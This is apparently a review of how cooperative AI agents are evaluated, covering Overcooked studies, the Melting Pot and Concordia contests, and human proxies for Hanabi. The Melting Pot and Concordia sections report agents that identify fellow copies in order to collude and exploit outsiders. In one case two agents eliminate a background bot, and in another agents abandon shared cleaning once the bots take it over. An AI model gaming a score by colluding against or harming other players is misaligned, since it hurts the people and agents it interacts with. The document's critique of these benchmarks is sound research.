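Kang and colleagues tested their method, state blocking, in the five original kitchens. It trains an agent with partners that are penalised for getting close to a chosen situation, so that they avoid it. The method gradually learns to block situations less often if they are hard to do without, such as picking up a plate. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for each of seven methods in each kitchen, without knowing which agent they had. State blocking came first in every kitchen, both with people and with a clone from the 2019 project. That clone and the recordings used to make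 it are public, so it is a held-out partner only if researchers choose not to train with it.

Kang and colleagues' comparison probably favors their method somewhat. They tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen, and their version of Fictitious Co-Play had 30 practice partners instead of 96 and included no untrained ones.

Their data also give a reason to doubt that cross-play scores predict results with people. In all five kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play had a higher cross-play score than E3T, a method whose practice partners sometimes act at random. Yet in games with people, the E3T agent averaged 2.6 deliveries and the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 1.4. These figures seem to count only the agent's own deliveries, not the team's, but the difference is large.

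### Can a high score come without cooperation?

In Counter Circuit, one cook can make and serve soup alone, so a good team score might mean the two cooks worked separately or a person made up for a useless agent. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested four agents in this layout and in Forced Coordination, first with copies of themselves and then with 31 people. All four methods train a best response to a pool of partners, but they build the pool differently.

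| Agent | Counter Circuit, clone | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, clone | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP did best with the clone and COLE tied for last, but with people COLE did best and HSP came third. The order changed less in Forced Coordination. With so few participants, some of these differences may be chance, but the 2019 clones were poor in these same two kitchens.

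To measure cooperation directly, Biswas and colleagues counted how often one player's action made a later action by the other possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They called such an exchange constructive if the item contributed to the goal and didn't just go back and forth. In Counter Circuit, teams of a person and an agent averaged fewer than two constructive exchanges per game. The agents ignored 70% to 98% of the human players' attempts to start one. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play scored zero when paired with a scripted partner that only put onions on the counter for the agent to collect.

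Biswas and colleagues also report that scores correlated strongly with constructive exchanges in Forced Coordination (0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). They conclude that the score is a good measure of cooperation only where the task requires cooperation. The strong correlation follows almost directly from the rules of Forced Coordination, where three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so 20 points require four exchanges. COLE's average of 56.87 points is 2.84 soups, which would take 11.37 exchanges, exactly the number they counted. Counting exchanges is therefore much more informative in Counter Circuit.

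If the soup gets made, working separately is fine for a person who also wants to work alone, but not for someone who keeps passing onions to an agent that ignores them. One remedy is to train agents to accept help. Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward of three of the methods. The agents made more of these exchanges without scoring noticeably lower, though this was a preliminary experiment without people. State blocking may help too. In Kang and colleagues' games with people, the state-blocking agent took 2.2 passed items per game, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary self-play agent.

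Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, raise a different objection to the original kitchens, which is that even where two cooks have to work together, they may not need to agree on a convention. Ordinary self-play agents did practically as well with separately trained partners as with copies of themselves, scoring 257 and 259 points respectively in Cramped Room, and 278 with both in Asymmetric Advantages.

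The other three kitchens had large gaps, so Gessler and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar situations caused them. They had ten agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth moment of those games. Each agent then trained with copies of itself, starting from the saved moments, and the researchers repeated this ten times during training. The agents never trained with one another, so they couldn't develop shared conventions. In Forced Coordination, cross-play rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. It rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring.

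This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that agents mainly need practice in more varied situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That goes a little too far, because a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where cooks have to agree on a direction. Their conclusion also matters less for tests with people, who can put an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Gessler and colleagues found that when a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents from the 2019 project could stop making progress altogether.

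Their replacement, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and can hide the current recipe from one of them. In some kitchens no fixed strategy works with every partner, so the cooks have to develop a way to communicate as they play. Training from saved moments was not enough to solve the new kitchens. Other-Play, the method that shuffled the colours in Hanabi, improved some results, but every method they tried did poorly in many kitchens, especially those where the cooks had to adapt during the game.

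## The Melting Pot contest: groups of agents meet hidden populations

Both cooks in Overcooked receive the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own score, and the players' interests only partly overlap. For example, fishing boats that share a stock of fish each want a large catch, but all of them lose if the stock collapses.

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 tested agents in four games of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, organised it with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe the design and results in *Melting Pot Contest*. They wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, by which they meant an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners.

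Each team submitted a group of agents, called the focal population, for each of four game worlds. The organisers then put some of these agents into the world with a hidden background population of their own agents. Teams could train in the four worlds as much as they liked, so only the other players were new.

### The four worlds

Each world is a grid, and an agent sees only the area around it, mostly ahead. Agents can't send messages, but they can watch what the others do.

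| World | Players | How a player earns reward | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eating apples in an orchard | Apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating ripe berries of three colours | A colour ripens faster the more of it there is, but players prefer different colours |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meeting another player | Defecting always pays the individual more, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators |
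| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claiming walls, which then pay out at random | Players can destroy walls and permanently remove each other with a beam |

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) gives the payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Players who have collected both kinds of token get a payoff in between.

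### Residents and visitors

To give the background agents, or bots, definite habits, the organisers trained them by rewarding particular behaviours, such as cleaning, and then combined these behaviours with short scripts. One bot in Clean Up cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it. Some bots in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until somebody defects against them once, and then defect for the rest of the game. The organisers tested each candidate in 10 to 30 games with other bots and rejected those that did not behave as intended. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents about 85 test scenarios built by training bots, which is quicker than programming every move by hand.

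A scenario consists of a world, a background population, and the number of focal and background players. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. In Clean Up, for example, visitors who never clean the river might join them. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority, and might enter a berry field where everyone else plants green berries.

A strategy can work well in one mode and badly in the other. A single visitor who never cleans the river will eat plenty of apples if the six residents keep it clean, but if most players never clean it, there will be no apples. Entrants didn't know in advance how many of their agents would play in a hidden scenario, so they had to prepare for both.

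### Scoring a group

The basic measure was the focal population's average return per player, or per-capita return. If a scenario has $m$ focal players and player $i$ can expect to earn $R_i$, it is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{focal}} R_i$$

Suppose five focal agents and two bots play Clean Up. Two of the focal agents spend most of their time cleaning and earn 10 each, while the other three earn 40 each. The focal return is $(10+10+40+40+40)/5 = 28$. In a second scenario, two focal agents visit five bots and earn 30 and 50, for a return of 40. Neither return includes the bots' earnings.

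Returns in different scenarios are not comparable, so AIcrowd (2023), the company that hosted the contest, rescaled them. In each scenario, the worst baseline agent from an earlier release of Melting Pot scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the baselines earned between 8 and 24 in the first Clean Up scenario and between 10 and 60 in the second, the focal group's returns of 28 and 40 become scores of $(28-8)/(24-8) = 1.25$ and $(40-10)/(60-10) = 0.6$. The final score was the average over each world's scenarios, and then over the four worlds.

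The organisers changed this scale during the contest. At first, a score of 1 meant the return of an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself, though in most scenarios the exploiter was also the best baseline. In AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the organisers told entrants not to expect any significant change in the ranking, but rescaling some scenarios does change how much they count in the average.

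### From registration to the final test

Under AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023), people could enter alone or in a team, but nobody could have two accounts or join two teams. Entrants trained their agents on their own computers by any method and uploaded them to AIcrowd, which ran the games. Each team could submit twice a day. On the server, each agent had one processor core, 3 gigabytes of memory and no external network access.

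More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, though not all of them submitted an agent.

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 hidden ones | 80 (20 for eight weak entries) | 23 | 8 |

In the ten-day practice phase, teams saw their scores on 12 hidden scenarios but not the bots in them, and could revise their agents and try again. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. The final 51 scenarios included the 12 from the practice phase, so teams could tune their agents to almost a quarter of the test in advance, though only by trial and error.

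The top three teams won $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, provided they published their code under an open-source licence. The organisers also offered up to $50,000 of computing credits to entrants from eligible countries. Partway through the contest, AIcrowd removed the sample videos of submissions from the leaderboard so that teams would not reveal how their agents behaved.

### The winning methods

The eight successful teams beat the baselines by a fair margin. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 26 entries from 12 of the teams and found an average score of about 1.2. This is higher than the best baseline by about a fifth of the gap between the best and worst baselines.

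The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for its agents in each world instead of using machine learning, and improved the rules by watching what went wrong. In Clean Up, for example, its agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. The cleaners joined the apple pickers if the river stayed clean or enough other players were already in the water.

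Qin and colleagues' team came second with a mixture of learned and hand-written strategies. They trained their agents to maximise the group's total reward, using a method that estimates how much each agent contributes to it. They also added a selfish bot to the training games for Clean Up. Several other teams changed the rewards their agents received in training. One rewarded agents for recent cleaning whenever anyone ate an apple, and another gave every agent the group's average reward.

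The top two teams did very well in some worlds and badly in others. Qin and colleagues mixed up the codes for red and blue berries and noticed the mistake only on the last day. They did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest but still finished second overall. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each world separately. They also suspected that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones, which would make the contest a weaker test of generalisation than they had intended.

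### High scores at other players' expense

An agent can sometimes raise its group's average return by defecting, although the Cooperative AI Foundation (2023) wrote before the contest, in *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, that "to attain a high per-capita return, agents must engage in cooperative behaviour". Suppose a focal agent in the prisoner's dilemma meets a bot that always cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, both earn 3. If it defects, it earns 5 and the bot earns nothing, so the focal return rises by 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5. Defecting against a cooperating focal agent would instead lower the focal average from 3 to 2.5. The best way to score is therefore to cooperate with other focal agents and exploit outsiders who allow it.

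Exploiting some of the bots lowers an agent's total score. Against a bot that defects forever after a single betrayal, an exploiter earns 5 in the first meeting and at most 1 in each later one. Over three meetings it earns at most 7, while an agent that cooperates throughout earns 9. But not all of the bots retaliated, and in Territory: Rooms a player who has been removed from the game can't retaliate.

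Several teams worked on getting their agents to recognise outsiders, so that the agents could treat them differently. In Territory: Rooms, the Marlshmallows agents began each game with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a bot and later tried to shoot it. Qin and colleagues' agents recognised each other by painting only the middle of each wall. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the rest, but it couldn't use the images to tell the two groups apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

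These signals are conventions, like those of self-play agents in Hanabi, but the entrants used them on purpose to find out who the strangers were.

In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the land. In a Clean Up scenario where the bots would clean if a focal agent started, the focal agents cleaned until the bots joined in, then left to eat apples. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the bots with low returns, especially if the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for people programming agents to do so.

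They suggest measuring the background players' returns as well. That would have exposed the killing in Territory: Rooms, but it would not make a good score by itself, because an agent would lose points for punishing a free rider and score very well by letting everyone exploit it.

Tešić and colleagues tried to separate cooperation from general competence. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to demand, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and modelled an entry's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a product of seven factors:

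$$\text{expected score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7} f_j, \qquad f_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ is how well it does when a demand is absent. The winning team's best entry had an estimated $\rho$ of 0.837 and an estimated ability of 0.416 for reciprocity. Its expected score is $0.837^7 = 0.29$ in a scenario with none of the demands and $0.837^6 \times 0.416 = 0.14$ in one that demands only reciprocity. One entry from a lower-ranked team had estimates of 0.811 for $\rho$ and 0.820 for reciprocity, so its expected score is 0.23 in both scenarios. In general, the higher-scoring entries had higher $\rho$, but some of the lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

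This fits what the organisers saw in the videos, but the evidence is limited. Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that went with lower scores, and their model does not account for the world in which a scenario took place. Among the public scenarios, only those in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma include bots that reciprocate. The winner was particularly weak in the prisoner's dilemma, so its low value for reciprocity may partly reflect trouble with that game.

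### The Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest at NeurIPS 2024 for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Concordia is a software framework for stories told in text. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. A program called the Game Master works out what happens and describes the result to the players.

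There were five kinds of story. In the first four, friends with different favourite pubs had to choose where to meet, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

All agents had to run on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one. Entrants wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. The organisers limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. They also gave each agent a character with its own memories and personality, which entrants did not know when they wrote their code.

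The contest attracted 197 people, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. During development, teams could submit once a day and see their scores on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios, again with resident and visitor modes, and with new places, times and background characters. A few of these characters were uncooperative, to test whether the agents could protect themselves. The five best agents then played in a final with each other and with a simple baseline called the rational agent. An agent's partners in the final therefore depended on who else had entered, as in the RoboCup drop-in games.

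The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest, and only five did significantly better than the rational agent. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each type of scenario that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, so some had probably overfitted. Gemma 2 was also small even for a 2024 model and sometimes produced meaningless output, so current models might do much better with the same code.

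Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess, which gives each player a single number based on wins and losses against other players. They also recomputed the final's rankings with three voting methods, which all gave the same order.

| Agent | Elo on hidden scenarios (rank of 26) | Elo in the final | Final rank by Elo | Final rank by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
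| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
| megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

The agent that led on the hidden scenarios, megamind, came last in the final by Elo, behind even the baseline. It chose a personality to counter the other players, while the winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground between the others while considering its own profit. These results suggest that changing the partners can reorder agents that look equally good. They are weaker evidence that countering works on the organisers' characters but not on good agents, because the five finalists were nearly level before the final. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points higher should win with probability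 $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so megamind's 24-point lead over taehun_cgcal gave it an expected 53% chance of winning. The voting methods also ranked megamind fourth in the final instead of last.

Some entrants again tried to recognise allies. Secret AIgent could detect copies of itself to cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found potential colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, so recognising allies did not help as it had in Melting Pot. Each agent was still scored on its own returns. To make the scores measure cooperation, the organisers relied on scenarios in which selfish behaviour usually backfires.

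Neither contest tested the agents with people. The Concordia organisers based their background characters on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. They chose these patterns by intuition and did not fit them to records of real people playing.

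## The Hanabi challenge of 2025: building and checking the human proxies

Unlike the characters in Concordia, the test partners in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) are based on records of real people's play. Dizdarević and colleagues trained four human proxies on 147,621 games of Hanabi that people played online, and host them on a server where entrants' agents can play with them. Earlier Hanabi contests used hand-written programs as partners, and the laboratories that built earlier human proxies kept them private.

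### Hidden programs and private proxies

The first Hanabi competition took place in 2018 at a conference on AI in games. In the mirror track, each agent played with copies of itself. In the mixed track, it played with a pool of programs the organisers did not reveal beforehand, according to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019). The competition had only three entries, plus two sample agents.

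James Goodman won both tracks. His agent searched possible continuations of the game and used Bayes' rule to estimate which of several known programs its current partner most resembled. It averaged 20.57 points in the mirror track and 13.28 in the mixed track. The runner-up averaged 17.52 and 12.85, so Goodman's agent led by about three points when agents played with copies of themselves, but by less than half a point when they played with unfamiliar partners.

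The pool was secret but fairly easy to guess. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) describes an entry that played by an ordered list of rules, which its developers improved with a genetic algorithm. To prepare for the mixed track, they tested their lists with seven programs from an earlier paper by the organisers. The real pool turned out to be similar to these seven, some of which played well and one of which made random legal moves.

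Bard and colleagues thought it unclear how well Goodman's agent would play with partners that did not come from published rules or the competition's own code. They also objected to the competition's lenient scoring. The leniency makes little difference when an agent plays with copies of itself, but it matters more among strangers, who misread each other's hints and run out of lives much more often.

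In 2019 the organisers added a track in which agents could adapt over repeated games with the same partners. Goodman's agent won again that year, according to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020).

Also in 2019, Bard and colleagues proposed a more careful test. The evaluator keeps a varied pool of held-out teams and runs at least 1,000 trials with each team. A trial has three steps:

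1. The candidate agent gets ten games that the held-out team has played without it.
2. It takes a random seat in that team and plays a single game.
3. The evaluator resets the agent, so that it remembers nothing in the next trial.

The agent can learn the team's conventions by watching the ten warm-up games. It might notice, for example, that these players discard their first card whenever they get a hint about the fifth colour. Over the 1,000 trials, the evaluator should use at least 100 different sets of warm-up games, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set.

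In games with three or more players, copies of a single held-out program fill every seat except the candidate's. Otherwise a team might fail through no fault of the candidate, because two different held-out programs misunderstood each other. Bard and colleagues also recommended pairing the held-out programs with each other and publishing the scores, because a pool whose members all play well together is not very diverse.

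Bard and colleagues expected researchers to publish standard pools of partners for this purpose, but existing programs were hard to combine. When they paired a trained agent with SmartBot, a strong hand-written program, SmartBot kept crashing because it was written on the assumption that no partner would make some of the moves the agent made.

Dizdarević and colleagues cite three papers from 2021 and 2022 that used human proxies or held-out human games to evaluate Hanabi agents. None of those proxies or games was available to anyone else, so other laboratories could not use them to test their own agents.

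### The recorded games

The games came from hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games, with an average score of 23.09 out of 25, and 46,525 three-player games, with an average of 22.94.

These averages are high, and the collection seems to leave out games that ended with a third mistake. People do lose games that way, and strict scoring gives those games 0, but the lowest score in the collection is 1 for two-player games and 2 for three-player games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used a separate sample of 425 completed two-player games from the same site, covering all skill levels, and their average score was only 18.52. The comparison is rough because the two collections were filtered differently, but the proxies were probably trained on unusually successful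 games, with few examples of how people play when a game is going badly.

Dizdarević and colleagues set aside 858 two-player games and 221 three-player games for testing, and the same numbers for validation, or choosing between versions of a program during development. They published the validation games and 1,000 training games of each kind, 3,079 games in total. They kept the rest private, partly to stop entrants from rebuilding the proxies and partly to encourage methods that need little human data. The published games serve roughly the same purpose for entrants as the ten warm-up games in the 2019 proposal.

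The data was split by game, so the same person may well have played in both the training and test games. Outsiders can't check this because the published games don't include player identifiers.

### A clone that loses its lives

The first stage was behavioural cloning. The clone is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. It learns to predict a player's next move from everything that player has seen and done so far, so each game provides one training sequence per player. The researchers shuffled the colours at random during training so that the clone could not learn habits that depended on a particular colour.

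After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score. So they were selecting for playing strength even at this stage, rather than for accuracy in predicting what people do.

They trained two clones for each number of players. The two-player clones averaged about 19 points in self-play but lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones did much worse, averaging about 5 and 7 points and losing all their lives in 76% and 66% of games.

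Clones often have this problem because they have learned only from positions that people reached. If a clone makes one odd move, the game enters a position unlike anything in the recordings, where its next move is likely to be odd too. Dizdarević and colleagues blame limited data for the especially poor three-player results. The three-player clones had fewer than half as many games to learn from as the two-player clones, and a player with two teammates also has twice as many possible hints to choose from.

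### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Nobody could use such partners to test an agent, so Dizdarević and colleagues trained the clones further with reinforcement learning. Copies of each clone played together for 5 billion steps and learned from their scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. The method is called HDR-IPPO, short for Human-Data-Regularised Independent Proximal Policy Optimisation. It minimises

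$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{BC}(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\big\|\,\pi^{HP}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid\tau)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the proxy's network, and $\tau$ for everything one player has seen and done so far. Given that history, $\pi^{BC}$ is the clone's probability for each possible next move and $\pi^{HP}_\theta$ is the proxy's. The clone stays frozen throughout. The proxy starts as an exact copy of it, so the penalty starts at zero.

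The first term, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}}$, gets smaller as the proxy learns to score more points. "Independent" means that each player learns from its own view of the game and treats its teammates as part of the environment. "Proximal" means that a single update can change the probability of a move only so far, which keeps one lucky game from changing the policy too much. Researchers usually maximise the PPO objective, so it needs a minus sign here.

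The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between scoring points and staying close to the clone. The two-player proxies used 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies used 0.1 and 0.15.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same, but swapping them generally changes the result, so the order matters. In HDR-IPPO the clone comes first. Suppose that in some position the clone gives a hint or discards with probability 0.5 each, while the proxy gives the hint with probability 0.99 and discards with probability 0.01. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is

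$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

If the clone gives the hint 99% of the time and the proxy makes each move half the time, the penalty is only 0.64. The penalty is much larger when the proxy gives up a move that the clone often makes than when it takes up one that the clone hardly ever makes.

This order helps a human proxy preserve the range of things people do, including habits that don't earn the most points. But it also leaves room for moves that people would not make. If the clone always gives the hint and the proxy does something else half the time, the penalty is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

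Since the clone's probabilities are fixed, reducing this penalty has the same effect as training the proxy to predict moves drawn from the clone. In the second stage, the proxy therefore keeps learning by imitation, but it imitates the clone instead of people. It does this in positions that arise when the proxies play together, including positions that people never reached, where the clone's choices may not resemble a person's.

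### What happens at zero

To test the effect of the penalty, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone and then eight agents from it, each with a different $\lambda$. The clone averaged 19.53 points in self-play and correctly predicted 67.4% of the moves that people made in the test games.

| λ | Perfect games in 5,000 | Zero-score games in 5,000 | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
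| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

Without the penalty, the agent learned to play competently with copies of itself. It never lost all three lives, and its worst game scored 13. But it did badly when paired with the clone it had started from, and its ability to predict human moves fell by half. It had replaced the human conventions with its own, as self-play agents tend to do. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, the agent predicted people almost as well as the clone did, but kept some of the clone's tendency to lose all its lives. Values around 0.2 avoided both problems, though the agent predicted human moves somewhat less accurately.

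The researchers separately tested training without the penalty, using otherwise the same settings as for the real proxies. The agents' self-play scores collapsed early in training and recovered only slowly. By the end, the three-player agent averaged 3.99 in self-play and only 6.93 with the human proxies. The clone it came from also scored only 7.19 in self-play, but it averaged 18.92 with two proxies.

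The two tests gave different results on whether an agent can learn to play well without the penalty. Dizdarević and colleagues attribute the difference to the training settings. But in both tests, the agent lost most of its ability to play with partners that follow human conventions.

### The checks on the finished proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked the four proxies in several ways. This table shows their results, with each clone's before the arrow and those of the proxy trained from it after. The clones' average scores are calculated from the reported improvements.

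| | Two players, first | Two players, second | Three players, first | Three players, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-play score | 19.6 → 22.55 | 19.0 → 22.97 | 5.2 → 20.88 | 7.3 → 21.21 |
| Zero-score games | 11.42% → 0.10% | 17.70% → 0.04% | 75.82% → 0.34% | 66.02% → 0.20% |
| Perfect games | 16.12% → 23.86% | 19.88% → 29.66% | 1.34% → 2.76% | 1.80% → 3.88% |
| Human moves the proxy predicted | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |
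| Change from the clone, in percentage points | −3 | −8 | −8 | −7 |

Reinforcement learning clearly fixed the clones' worst fault, and all four proxies can finish a game, as a test partner must. But their high self-play scores are not evidence that they play like people, because an agent trained without any penalty can also get high scores.

The two-player proxies score close to the recorded human average of 23.09, but the three-player proxies average about 21, compared with 22.94 for people. This gap is almost as large as the standard deviation of the human scores (2.10). The missing failures in the human data account for little of it, because leaving out the proxies' few zero-score games would raise their averages by less than 0.1. An entrant in the three-player challenge therefore plays with partners that, at least among themselves, play worse than the people they are supposed to represent.

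**Cross-play with the clones.** The researchers also mixed proxies and clones in the same teams and ran 15,000 games for each seating order. The clones scored much better with proxies than with copies of themselves. In the three-player game, the median score was at least 17 even when two clones played with one proxy. The averages were much lower than the medians because teams tended either to play very well or to lose all their lives.

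This is good evidence that the proxies kept the clone's strategies, though Dizdarević and colleagues take it as evidence that they kept the human strategies. A strong partner could in principle raise a weak player's score without sharing its conventions, but the two-player agent without a penalty was also strong, and the clone did worse with it than with a copy of itself. Still, each proxy started as a clone and was penalized for every departure from it, so the result would have been more informative if the partner had come from a different source than the proxy.

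The test games allow a more direct comparison with people because the clones and proxies were not trained on them. The researchers gave each program the history that a person had seen and checked whether its most likely move matched the person's. The two-player proxies were right 63% of the time. The person's move was among their two most likely moves 82% of the time and among their four most likely 95% of the time. The three-player proxies were right less often, but the person's move was among the six most likely moves 87% of the time for one proxy and 88% for the other.

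Hanabi often has more than one sensible move, so no program could reach 100%. The 63% is well above the 33% for the competent two-player agent that had dropped the human conventions. This gap is probably the best evidence that the two-player proxies resemble the recorded players.

But every proxy was less accurate than its clone. The cross-entropy loss, which rises as a program gives less probability to the moves people actually made, also got worse for all four, by 0.05 to 0.08. In the three-player game, accuracy dropped from 51% to 43% and 44%, so the proxies lost about one in seven of the clones' correct predictions. These were also the proxies with the smallest penalties. (The drop of 8 points for the second two-player proxy may be too large. The two clones averaged 67%, according to another set of figures in the paper, which would make it about 5 points.)

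The proxies may have to lose some accuracy to finish their games. The clones predict people better, but they can't play for long without making serious mistakes. By using the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues chose a partner that plays competently but is somewhat less like a person.

The last numerical check uses two measures of behaviour from *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020). Information per play is the average share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that a player knows when playing it. If a player plays one card knowing both, one knowing only its colour and one knowing neither, the value is $(2+1+0)/(3 \times 2) = 0.5$. Communicativeness is the share of turns with a hint token available that a player uses to give a hint.

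| | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People, two players | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| People, three players | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The values are very close, but they are weak evidence about conventions. If a whole team agreed to swap the meanings of two kinds of hint, its members could hint just as often and know just as much about their cards, so neither measure would have to change. But a newcomer would misread those hints. The match is also hard to judge without the same figures for a program that plays unlike people.

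Finally, the researchers reviewed a two-player game between proxies move by move. They judged that 58 of the 66 moves (88%) followed human conventions. They describe the eight lapses as human-like, mostly cases of confusing one convention with another. On the third move, for instance, a proxy gave a hint that looked like a standard way to protect a 2, but that convention did not apply. Three other lapses are harder to explain that way, because a proxy went three turns in a row without playing a blue 3 that it should have played. This was a single game, and the 88% would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for real players.

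### One community's conventions

Dizdarević and colleagues report that all the recorded games follow the conventions of the H-Group, a community founded in 2016 that plays on hanab.live and publishes its conventions online. The people in the recordings are therefore not typical Hanabi players. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read. According to the guide, if newcomers play with the group without reading it first, their games will be like people "trying to find each other in a dark room".

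A few of the basic ideas are enough to show how much meaning a hint can carry:

- A player's *chop* is the oldest card in their hand that no hint has touched. It is the next card they will discard, so their teammates need to watch it.
- Each hint is about one card, the *focus*, even if it touches several. If a hint touches several new cards and one of them is the chop, the chop is the focus. If it isn't among them, the focus is the newest of those cards.
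- A hint whose focus is not the chop means that the card is playable, now or soon. A hint that focuses on the chop may instead mean "don't discard this".
- A *finesse* gets a card played without any hint touching it.

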